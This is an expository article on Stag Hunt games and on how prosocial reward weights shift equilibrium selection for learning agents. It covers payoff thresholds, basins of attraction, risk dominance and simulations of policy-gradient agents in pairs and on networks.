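# Prosocial preferences and equilibrium selection when learning agents play Stag Hunts over time

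## The Stag Hunt, Markov games and agents that learn

The Stag Hunt is a two-player game with two stable outcomes. Either both players take a risk and do well, or both play safe and do less well. Game theorists use it to study trust, because a player can reach the better outcome only by relying on the other. Machine learning researchers use it to study agents that learn by trial and error, which often settle on the safe outcome even though all of them would earn more from the risky one. One remedy is to make an agent's reward depend partly on its partner's.

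The Stag Hunt is named after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* in which a group is hunting a deer, each hunter must stay at his post, and a hare runs past. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduces the story to a choice between deer and hare and finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Both men get what they want if both row, but the worst outcome for either is to row while the other sits still.

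### Two equilibria in one payoff table

Each player chooses whether to hunt the stag or forage for mushrooms without seeing the other's choice. If both hunt, each gets h. If only one hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager gets c. If both forage, each gets m. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) call the game a generalized Stag Hunt whenever h > c ≥ m > g. The running example has h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first.

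| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Player 1 forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950. When both players hunt, a player who switches to foraging drops from 2 to 1, so joint hunting is an equilibrium. When both forage, a player who switches to hunting drops from 1 to −2, so joint foraging is also an equilibrium. In the two remaining cells, the lone hunter would gain 3 by switching to foraging, so neither cell is an equilibrium.

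Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. That alone does not tell a player what to do. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will hunt with probability p. Hunting then pays 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average, and foraging pays 1 whatever happens. Hunting is at least as good when 4p − 2 ≥ 1, that is, when p ≥ 3/4. This lowest sufficient probability is the threshold belief, p*. In the general game

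p* = (m − g) / [(h − c) + (m − g)],

the loss from hunting alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from hunting together. A selfish player in the standing example needs to be three-quarters sure of the partner. Skyrms's own numbers (4 for a joint hunt, 3 for a hare, 0 for hunting alone) are the same table with 2 added to every payoff, and the threshold is the same.

### Where a pair ends up

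Peysakhovich and Lerer use the threshold to explain how a pair can end up at the worse outcome. Each player starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt, plays the best reply to it, and then adjusts it toward what the other did. If both beliefs start above 3/4, both players hunt, both beliefs rise, and both hunt again. If both start below 3/4, both players forage and grow more certain that the other will forage. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium.

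When one player starts above the threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on the learning rule. If beliefs move by 0.1 a round, a pair that starts at 0.8 and 0.5 moves to 0.7 and 0.6 after one round, because the first player met a forager and the second met a hunter. Both are now below the threshold, so they forage from then on. A pair that starts at 0.95 and 0.7 moves to 0.85 and 0.8, and hunts from then on. If each starting belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a pair is certain to end up hunting one time in sixteen and certain to end up foraging nine times in sixteen. The other six times in sixteen, one player starts above the threshold and the other below.

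(There is a third equilibrium, in which each player hunts with probability exactly 3/4 and is indifferent between the two actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside because any small change in belief pushes the pair away from it.)

In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the term risk dominance for the appeal of the safer equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Each player would lose 1 by deviating from joint hunting and 3 by deviating from joint foraging. The products are 1 and 9, so foraging is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does best against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, hunting yields an average payoff of 0 and foraging yields 1. Equivalently,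 foraging is risk-dominant when p* is above one half.

Foraging is not risk-dominant in every Stag Hunt. If g rises from −2 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3 and joint hunting becomes both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Peysakhovich and Lerer obscure this by calling joint foraging "the" risk-dominant equilibrium, and in a footnote they reverse the test, so that a threshold above one half would favour hunting. Their account of the basins gives the right direction, since a higher threshold makes the basin for hunting smaller.

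Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first among the criteria a rational player should follow, though Harsanyi later changed his mind. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, doubt that players can simply choose the better outcome, and they illustrate this with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. They expect many people to hesitate, even after a chance to talk. Hesitating is reasonable, because accepting has a positive expected payoff only if the stranger accepts with a probability above 0.9.

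### Why a Stag Hunt is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Stag Hunt the best outcome is already an equilibrium, and, as van Damme and Carlsson note, the players need no binding agreement to sustain it. Their difficulty is coordination. The Prisoner's Dilemma differs in a single inequality, because c, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, is now greater than h, the payoff for mutual cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so no belief about the partner makes cooperation the selfish choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players worse off than if both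 had cooperated.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt as social dilemmas. They separate two motives for defecting: greed, when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one (c > h), and fear, when mutual defection pays more than being the lone cooperator (m > g). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. Below, "social dilemma" is used more narrowly to mean a game whose best joint outcome is not an equilibrium. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) similarly requires that a single defector could exploit the cooperative arrangement.

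To keep two agents cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer has to change their preferences permanently, because a selfish agent will defect as soon as it can. In a Stag Hunt, the designer only has to get them to the better equilibrium. Once there, a selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt does best by hunting too, so the designer could in principle remove the agents' concern for each other. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, whereas in a Stag Hunt a partner who sees that the agent reliably hunts earns the most by joining in. Success with prosocial rewards in one kind of game is therefore weak evidence about the other.

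Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In Skyrms's example, each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, and players choose between defecting forever and cooperating until the other defects. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each on average, and two defectors earn 5 each. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 7, and the cooperator earns 4. These totals form a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3. But Peysakhovich and Lerer observe that letting players react to the past adds no better outcome to a game that is already a Stag Hunt, because its best outcome is already an equilibrium.

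### Games that unfold over many steps

A payoff table represents hunting as one act. In most situations of interest, hunting is a long series of acts, for which the standard model is the Markov game. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought this model into reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. At the time, researchers in the field usually modeled one adaptive agent and treated any others as fixed parts of its surroundings.

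A two-player Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule, a reward rule for each agent and a discount factor. At every step both agents act at once. The state and the two actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, and an agent's value is its expected discounted total:

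V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 ten steps from now counts for about 1.7 in the present. The payoff table is the special case of a Markov game with a single state.

In a simple example, two agents move around a small square grid with a stag and a few plants. The state is the position of everything on the grid, and each action is a step in one of four directions. An agent that walks onto a plant earns a little. If both agents reach the stag on the same step, both earn a lot, but an agent that reaches it alone gets hurt. An agent hunts by approaching the stag over many steps, not by choosing a single "hunt" action. It may wait for its partner, and it can turn back halfway if the partner wanders off. Leibo and colleagues insist that cooperation is a property of policies and comes in degrees.

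One can still recover a payoff table by taking one policy that hunts and one that forages, playing all four pairings, and entering the long-run values as h, g, c and m. The table describes only these two finished policies and leaves out the ineffective, partly random ones that agents start with.

### How an independent learner improves

An independent learner learns from its own reward and treats the other agent as part of the environment. Two families of methods recur in the literature.

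In policy gradient methods, the agent adjusts its policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that produces a probability for each action. The agent plays, records the reward that followed each action, and changes the network's parameters so that actions with better results become more likely. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes this as gradient ascent on the policy's value, meaning repeated small steps in the direction that raises the value fastest. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, suppose the agent hunts with probability x and its partner with probability q. The agent's expected reward is x(4q − 2) + (1 − x), and its slope in x is 4q − 3. The agent therefore moves toward hunting when q is above 3/4 and away from it when q is below. The threshold is the same even though the agent holds no beliefs. If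 two untrained agents each hunt half the time, both have a slope of −1, so both hunt less, which makes the other's slope more negative.

Q-learning works through estimates. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its current guess at the discounted reward that will follow. After taking a, receiving r and arriving in s′, it corrects the guess:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

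where η is a small step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries one at random. In the one-shot game there is no next state, and the bracket reduces to r − Q. Let η be 0.1, and suppose that the agent rates hunting at 1.2 and foraging at 1. One hunt alone, at −2, lowers its estimate of hunting to 0.88, and the agent goes over to foraging. It now needs two successful joint hunts to bring the estimate back above 1, and it hunts only when it happens to experiment.

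The partner, meanwhile, is learning from the same events. Garrido-Merchán explains why the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning then no longer holds. If the partner's policy stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it gives a best response to that partner. If the partner's policy changes, the rewards and transitions that the agent experiences change too, even though the game stays the same, and the agent's stored experience reflects the partner's old policy.

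Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, under minimal conditions, no learning rule can lead to Nash equilibria in all games. In the Stag Hunt, however, learning dynamics tend to push both players toward one of the two pure outcomes, though which one remains uncertain. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that if independent learners settle on fixed choices, those choices form a Nash equilibrium.

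### Concern for a partner as a change of reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent by the reward on which it trains. If R₁ is the agent's own reward and R₂ its partner's, the agent learns to maximise

U₁ = (1 − α)R₁ + αR₂.

The weight α is the agent's prosociality. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it is selfless. In the running example, an agent with α = 0.5 that hunts alone receives a training reward of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, where a selfish agent would receive −2. The agent's payoff in the game is still −2, and the original payoffs are the right measure of whether changing the training reward helped.

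Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses α for the weight on the agent's own reward and β for the weight on the other's. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses λ for the concern for others, with 0 for a selfish agent and negative values for a hostile one.

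A prosocial reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prosocial outcome. Two selfish agents that trust each other will hunt together, while two agents that care about each other may still never learn to meet at the stag. Observers also can't reliably infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. An agent may hunt because it cares about its partner or because it expects its partner to hunt too, and an observer can tell which only by knowing what the agent expected. In the standing example, an agent that hunts when it believes its partner has a 60% chance of joining is not maximising its own reward, since its average reward is 0.4 from hunting and 1 from foraging.

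The opposite mistake is to read safe play as selfishness, since an agent with any α can doubt that enough others will join the hunt. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), language-model agents played a group stag hunt that needed six hunters, and they chose the stag less often as training went on. They wrote that relying on others was risky because only four had come last time, and they did not dwell on self-interest. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice, but these match the doubt in the threshold belief.

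Three questions about prosocial rewards remain. The first is whether they change which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches, and whether it is enough to change the rewards of only one agent. The second is how the effect changes when hunting takes many steps across a grid and the agents have to discover how to do it. The third is whether the pair keeps hunting stag as both agents continue to learn and make small mistakes, or returns to foraging.

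## How concern for a partner moves the threshold in a one-shot game

A selfish agent in the running example hunts stag only if it is at least three-quarters sure that its partner will too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that prosociality lowers this threshold in every generalized Stag Hunt. They also prove that a sufficiently prosocial agent can lead a selfish partner to hunt stag without any change to the partner's reward.

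### The theorem

When both agents do the same thing, their rewards are equal and the weight α has no effect, so joint hunting is still worth h and joint foraging is still worth m. When their actions differ, each agent also counts the other's reward. Hunting alone is then worth (1 − α)g + αc, and foraging while the partner hunts is worth (1 − α)c + αg. Since c is greater than g, this raises the value of hunting alone by α(c − g) and lowers the value of leaving the partner to hunt alone by the same amount.

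Suppose the agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p. It does at least as well by hunting when

ph + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m.

If the partner hunts, the agent gains (h − c) + α(c − g) by hunting too. If the partner forages, the agent loses (m − g) − α(c − g) by hunting. As before, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. The α terms cancel in that sum, which leaves

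p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Only the numerator contains α, so the threshold falls linearly as α rises. In the running example, the threshold is 3(1 − α)/4, which is 3/4 for a selfish agent (α = 0), 3/8 for a fully prosocial one (α = 1/2) and 0 for a selfless one (α = 1).

To turn this into a claim about basins of attraction, Peysakhovich and Lerer also have to check whether prosociality changes the equilibria. Joint hunting gives each agent h, the highest payoff in the table, so neither agent gains by leaving it at any α. A forager whose partner is hunting always does better by hunting too, because h is greater than both c and g and therefore greater than any weighted average of them, so the mismatched cells never become equilibria. Prosociality can remove only the joint foraging equilibrium. Raising either agent's α therefore enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which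 the pair ends up hunting.

Some measures of altruism miss this effect because they depend only on which outcomes are equilibria. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, define a game's altruism level as the smallest weight on social welfare at which a socially optimal outcome becomes an equilibrium. Every Stag Hunt scores zero, since joint hunting is already an equilibrium for two selfish agents. But in the running example, full prosociality halves the confidence an agent needs before it will hunt.

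### When one prosocial agent is enough

The threshold reaches zero at

α* = (m − g) / (c − g).

When α equals α*, hunting is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than foraging and is strictly better unless the partner is certain to forage. When α is above α*, hunting is strictly better even if the partner is certain to forage.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) uses a standard Stag Hunt with h = 5, c = 4, m = 2 and g = 0. Here α* is 2/4, which a fully prosocial agent just reaches. To that agent, hunting alone is worth 2 (the average of 0 and 4), the same as joint foraging. If its partner hunts, it gets 5 by hunting and 2 by foraging. It therefore never does better by foraging, whatever it expects its partner to do. Now suppose that its partner is selfish, with a threshold of 2/3. The partner sees one hunt after another,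 its belief that the agent will hunt rises past 2/3, and it starts hunting too. One prosocial agent is enough to get both hunting because its choice no longer depends on its partner's, and a selfish agent's best reply to a reliable hunter is to hunt, which earns it 5 instead of 4.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a similar division of roles among agents that play equilibrium strategies and evolve over generations. Sufficiently altruistic agents always cooperate in a Stag Hunt. Less altruistic agents cooperate with them but randomize when they meet each other.

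How high α* is depends on what the forager gets while its partner hunts alone. Rearranging the formula shows that α* is at most 1/2 exactly when c + g ≥ 2m, that is, when a lone hunt leaves the two agents with at least as much in total as joint foraging does. When c = m, the forager gains nothing from its partner's hunting, and α* equals 1. Only a selfless agent reaches it. This is the situation in the running example and in any version of the story in which a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. (One version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper puts the required weight strictly below 1, which is correct only if c is greater than m. Another version allows it to equal 1.)

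Even a selfless agent can stall when c = m. If its partner has stopped hunting altogether, the partner gets m whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. A policy-gradient learner then has a slope of zero, so its policy stops changing. Occasional random hunts by the partner end the stall, because the selfless agent's slope is positive whenever its partner's chance of hunting is above zero.

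Two selfish agents could get the same threshold through a contract. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents that commit in advance to hand over a fixed share of their rewards. If two agents each hand over a share α, each ends up with (1 − α) of its own reward plus α of the other's. This equals the prosocial reward, except that the agents actually receive it. Willis and colleagues look for the smallest transfers that make cooperation dominant. In a two-player Stag Hunt with equal transfers, the smallest share is α*.

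One argument for preferring contracts is that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt a concern for others. Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that in Stag Hunts, an agent that raises its α also raises its own expected payoff once learning has settled, which would give it a reason. This leaves out the payoff the agent loses during learning, which can be considerable.

### More than two actions

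Peysakhovich and Lerer extend the theorem to symmetric two-player games with N actions each. The only pure equilibria must be those in which both players choose the same action, and any two of the actions, taken by themselves, must form a generalized Stag Hunt. In such games, there is a weight ᾱ such that, if either agent's prosociality is above it, the pair can converge only to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

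Suppose both agents have settled on one of the worse actions. For the prosocial agent, switching to a better action is like hunting while its partner forages. If the agent's α is above the α* for those two actions, it prefers to switch, so the worse outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In their proof, Peysakhovich and Lerer draw the stronger conclusion that each better action weakly dominates each worse one. This doesn't quite follow, because comparing two actions at a time leaves out what happens when the partner plays a third, but the best outcome is still the only pure equilibrium left.

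The corollary gives no guarantee in weak-link games, one of the cases that motivate it. In these games, each player chooses a costly effort and output depends on the lower of the two. Peysakhovich and Lerer present the generalized Stag Hunt as an extension of them. Suppose each unit of the lower effort adds v to both players' payoffs, and each unit of a player's own effort subtracts k from that player's payoff, with k less than v. For any two effort levels, the threshold for choosing the higher one is then (1 − α)k/v. Prosociality lowers this threshold, consistent with the theorem. But a player who makes the lower effort gets the same payoff however hard the other works, so c = m for every pair of levels. The corollary therefore requires α to exceed 1, which is impossible.

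### Starting beliefs in the running example

Starting beliefs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A pair is undecided when one player's belief is above that player's threshold and the other's is below. The lower thresholds change the shares as follows.

| | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two selfish agents** | 1/16 (6%) | 9/16 (56%) | 6/16 (38%) |
| **One selfish, one fully prosocial** | 5/32 (16%) | 9/32 (28%) | 18/32 (56%) |
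| **Two fully prosocial agents** | 25/64 (39%) | 9/64 (14%) | 30/64 (47%) |

Making one agent fully prosocial halves the share of pairs that are certain to forage. The pairs that are no longer certain to forage all become undecided, because their selfish partner still starts below 3/4. The pairs that become certain to hunt were previously undecided, with the selfish partner starting above 3/4 and the prosocial agent starting between 3/8 and 3/4. With two prosocial agents, certain hunting is almost three times as common as certain foraging.

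A pair in the undecided region can settle on either hunting or foraging. Suppose a prosocial agent and a selfish partner both start with a belief of 0.6, and beliefs move by 0.1 a round. Two selfish agents would forage from the first round. In this pair, the prosocial agent hunts alone for two rounds, which lowers its own belief to 0.4 and raises its partner's to 0.8. Both beliefs are now above their thresholds, so both agents hunt from the third round. The two lone hunts earn the prosocial agent 6 points less than foraging would have. Each joint hunt earns it 1 point more than foraging, so it needs six of them to make up the loss.

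If the prosocial agent instead starts at 0.5 and its partner at 0.4, the prosocial agent again hunts alone twice. By then its belief has dropped to 0.3 and its partner's has risen only to 0.6, so both forage from then on, and the prosocial agent never recovers the 6 points.

### How the undecided pairs divide

For policy-gradient learners, one can work out the split exactly. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analyze two players who each follow the exact slope of their expected payoff in very small steps. Let the agents hunt with probabilities x and q, let p₁* and p₂* be their thresholds, and write D for the denominator h + m − g − c. The slope is D(q − p₁*) for the first agent and D(x − p₂*) for the second. D is the same for both because it doesn't contain α. Adding the two slopes gives

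D[(x + q) − (p₁* + p₂*)].

So if x + q starts above the sum of the thresholds, it keeps rising and the pair ends up hunting, and if it starts below, it keeps falling and the pair ends up foraging. If the starting probabilities in the running example are uniformly random, the share of pairs that end up hunting is 1/8 (13%) when both agents are selfish, 49/128 (38%) when one is fully prosocial and 23/32 (72%) when both are.

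Other learning rules divide the undecided region differently. Panageas and Piliouras study replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it does than the agent's current average. In their game, where both selfish thresholds are 2/3, they calculate that about 26% of uniformly random starts lead to hunting. Gradient ascent gives 2/9, or about 22%, for the same game. This difference is small compared with the effect of the thresholds.

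Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, give an upper bound on how often policy gradient finds the better equilibrium. They write ε for the ratio (h − c)/(m − g), the gain from joining a hunter divided by the loss from hunting alone. If both agents' starting probabilities are uniformly random, the chance of ending up at joint hunting is at most

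(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

Since the threshold is p* = 1/(1 + ε), the bound equals 1 − p*², the probability that at least one agent starts above the threshold. The bound therefore counts every pair in which only one agent starts above it as a success.

The bound also holds for two equally prosocial agents if p* is their new threshold. Tang and colleagues state their result only for ε below 1, and prosociality can raise the ratio above 1, but their proof never uses that restriction. The table below applies the bound to the payoffs from their simulations (h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and four values of g) and compares it with the exact share for gradient ascent.

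| g | Selfish: p* | Selfish: upper bound | Selfish: exact share | Fully prosocial: p* | Fully prosocial: upper bound | Fully prosocial: exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4% | 0.29 | 92% | 84% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.4% | 0.43 | 81% | 63% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.07% | 0.47 | 78% | 56% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.49 | 76% | 53% |

At g = −20, the upper bound rises from about 9% for two selfish agents to about 81% for two fully prosocial ones. The bound for selfish agents is far above the exact share. Tang and colleagues infer from this bound that the number of restarts needed to find joint hunting grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. The exact share shrinks with the square of ε, so the true number grows much faster. At g = −20, two selfish agents with exact gradients would need about 240 restarts on average, whereas the bound implies only that they would need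 at least 11 or 12.

### When hunting becomes risk-dominant

In the last rows of the table, the prosocial threshold creeps up toward one half but doesn't cross it. This holds in general. With α = 0.5 for both agents, the two mismatched cells are worth the same to each of them, namely (c + g)/2. Against a partner who picks at random, hunting and foraging are then equally exposed to a mismatch, and the only remaining difference is that joint hunting pays h and joint foraging pays m. Hunting is therefore the better choice. In symbols,

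p* = 1/2 − (h − m) / [2(h + m − g − c)],

which is always below 1/2 because h is greater than m. So two fully prosocial agents make hunting risk-dominant however severe the penalty for hunting alone. A harsher penalty only narrows the margin.

When the agents differ in prosociality, the test has to use both thresholds. Risk dominance compares the products of the losses from deviating, here measured in the rewards on which the agents train. Dividing both products by D² turns the condition for hunting into (1 − p₁*)(1 − p₂*) > p₁*p₂*, which simplifies to

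p₁* + p₂* < 1.

An appendix to *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves the equivalent condition for all two-action coordination games, confirming that the test in Peysakhovich and Lerer's footnote is the wrong way round. In the running example, making one agent fully prosocial lowers the sum of the thresholds from 3/2 to 9/8, so foraging stays risk-dominant. Making both agents fully prosocial lowers it to 3/4, and hunting becomes risk-dominant.

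Substituting the formula for p* gives the condition in terms of the weights:

α₁ + α₂ > 1 − (h − m)/(c − g).

Only the sum of the two agents' α values matters. In the running example it must exceed 2/3, so two agents with α = 0.35 would be enough, as would one with α = 0.7 and a selfish partner. As the penalty for hunting alone grows, the required sum approaches 1. Two fully prosocial agents always meet the requirement, but a single agent with α = 0.5 and a selfish partner can't when the penalty is severe.

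The distinction matters for learners that explore. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* analyzes a smoothed form of Q-learning in which exploration pulls each agent toward choosing at random. If both thresholds are above one half, a strong enough burst of exploration by either agent moves the pair to joint foraging, even if they were hunting before. If one threshold is above one half and the other below, the outcome depends on how much each agent explores and when. In the running example, both thresholds start above one half, and making one agent fully prosocial moves one of them below it. This doesn't change which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but exploration no longer inevitably leads to foraging.

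### Where the assumptions matter

The percentages above depend heavily on uniform starting points. In the running example, two fully prosocial agents forage if both begin with beliefs below 3/8, just as two selfish ones would. An untrained neural network often begins close to an even split between its actions. If both agents start at exactly one half, then x + q = 1, and exact gradient ascent leads to hunting only if the thresholds sum to less than 1. In the running example, making one agent fully prosocial would then not change the final outcome, but making both fully prosocial would move the pair from foraging to hunting. Real training is noisier, so actual pairs will not all match this prediction.

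The argument that one prosocial agent is enough also depends on the partner learning, as Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge in a footnote. Against a partner that always forages, an agent with α above α* keeps hunting alone indefinitely and collects g every round. An agent with a moderate α eventually stops hunting, because its belief that the partner will hunt falls below its threshold. Prosociality does help when the partner is willing but unreliable. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem with the same threshold for games where c = m. In the running example, a selfish agent stops hunting if its partner fails to show up in more than 25% of rounds, while a fully prosocial agent tolerates a failure rate of up to 62.5%.

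Finally, the payoffs have to satisfy the Stag Hunt inequalities. The most important is c > g, which means that a lone hunter does worse than the forager. Suppose a lone hunter frightens off the forager's food, so that h = 2, m = 1, g = 0 and c = −1. Joint hunting and joint foraging are still the two pure equilibria, but the threshold is 1/4 for a selfish agent and 3/8 for a fully prosocial one. Here concern for the partner makes an agent more reluctant to hunt, because a failed hunt hurts the partner more than it hurts the hunter.

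Larger games may satisfy the inequalities in some places and violate them in others. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a very high α is risky in such games because the agent may harm itself without increasing the pair's total reward. They therefore concentrate on weights up to 0.5, at which an agent accepts a loss only when the total rises. In the running example, a fully prosocial agent that gives its partner a 40% chance of hunting will hunt even though it expects to earn 1.4 less than by foraging, because it expects the pair to earn 0.2 more. In games with c = m, however, α* is 1, so no weight up to 0.5 makes an agent indifferent to what its partner will do.

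## Simulated learners in one-shot games

The results so far describe idealised agents that follow exact gradients or update well-defined beliefs. Trained agents start with roughly random policies and learn only from the rewards they receive. Several research groups have trained such agents on one-shot Stag Hunts.

### One prosocial agent or two

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient agents with h = 2 and c = m = 1, and varied both the payoff for hunting alone and the agents' prosociality. In the paper's first version, each pair played 2,000 rounds, and each agent had a 5% chance per round of picking its action at random. They trained 100 pairs per setting and averaged behaviour over the last 100 rounds. Because of the random actions, even agents that have fully learned to hunt both do so in only about 95% of rounds.

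In one set of runs, both agents were made more prosocial. In another, one agent stayed selfish and only its partner, called the Teacher, was made more prosocial. Selfish pairs did poorly, and prosociality made joint hunting more common in both sets of runs. The first version of the paper claims only that one prosocial agent does better than none, while the later version claims that one helped almost as much as two.

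Exact gradient ascent supports the stronger claim only when the penalty is mild. From an even split between hunting and foraging, two selfish agents with these payoffs end up hunting only if g is above 0. If one agent is fully prosocial, the cut-off falls to −1, and if both are, they end up hunting at any g. Random starting points make these cut-offs less sharp but leave a gap. In the running example, making the second agent prosocial raises the share of pairs that hunt by more than making the first one prosocial does. The near-tie in the simulations therefore applies to noisy learners at the penalties Peysakhovich and Lerer tried, and it need not hold at severe ones.

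The learning rule matters as well as the reward. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports a Stag Hunt in which three learning rules led selfish agents to hunt together in all 30 runs, while the other rules did so inconsistently. With the payoffs used (h = 5, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0), the threshold is exactly one half, so neither outcome is risk-dominant and hunting is far easier to reach than in the running example, although the paper presents the game as high-risk. One of the three successful rules failed in a different coordination game, and the paper suggests that this Stag Hunt may have suited it.

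*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) discusses agents that repeat rewarded actions more often and occasionally act at random. Earlier work had shown that such agents can settle on joint foraging instead of joint hunting. The paper attributes this to the risk dominance of foraging.

### Five players on a network

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained groups of five on networks, where each player picks one action and uses it in a Stag Hunt with every neighbour. In a star network, the player at the centre plays with the other four, who each play only with the centre. In a fully connected network, everyone plays with everyone else. A prosocial agent here mixes its own reward with the group's average. Peysakhovich and Lerer chose the average over the sum because, in a large group, an agent that counted the sum would almost ignore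 its own reward.

Making only the central agent in the star network prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group ended up hunting. In the fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

The payoffs of the running example show why. An outer player in the star plays only with the centre, so once the centre reliably hunts, the outer player does best by hunting too. In the fully connected network, a selfish player does best by hunting only if its four neighbours hunt at least three-quarters of the time on average. If one of them always hunts, the threshold for the other three is only slightly lower, at two-thirds.

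The network also affects whether the prosocial agent will hunt. Suppose that each player's reward is the average over its games and that the agent puts half its weight on its own reward and half on the group's average. At the centre of the star, the agent prefers to hunt if its neighbours do so with probability 0.45 or more, because they play only with it. In the fully connected network, it takes part in only one of each neighbour's four games, so the threshold rises to 0.64. If all players start by hunting with probability 0.5, the agent moves toward hunting in the star and away from it in the fully connected network. Peysakhovich and Lerer also mention that when an agent has little influence on other players' payoffs, counting those payoffs makes its training reward noisier and can slow its learning.

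### Why prosocial groups fail at the weak-link game

The group's hardest task was a weak-link game, in which each of the five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

A × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

With A = 2, each player gets 5 if everyone chooses 5, and nothing if everyone chooses 0. Every common effort level is an equilibrium, because a player who alone goes above it gets nothing back for the extra effort, and a player who drops below it loses 2 for each unit of effort saved. Coordination on the best equilibrium remained poor even when Peysakhovich and Lerer made all five agents prosocial and set A high.

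Learning stalls early in weak-link games mainly because of the number of players who have to choose high effort at the same time. The theorem on α gives no guarantee in these games, but that alone doesn't explain why learning stalls so early.

When A = 2, adding one unit of effort costs an agent 1 and brings in 2 if all four other players choose at least the agent's new effort level. A selfish agent therefore needs the probability of that to be at least 0.5 to break even on average. An agent that puts half its weight on the five-player average gives a total weight of 0.6 to its own reward and 0.1 to each of the others', so the extra unit costs it only 0.6. If the others match its effort, all five players gain 2, which is worth 2 to the agent, so it breaks even at a probability of 0.3.

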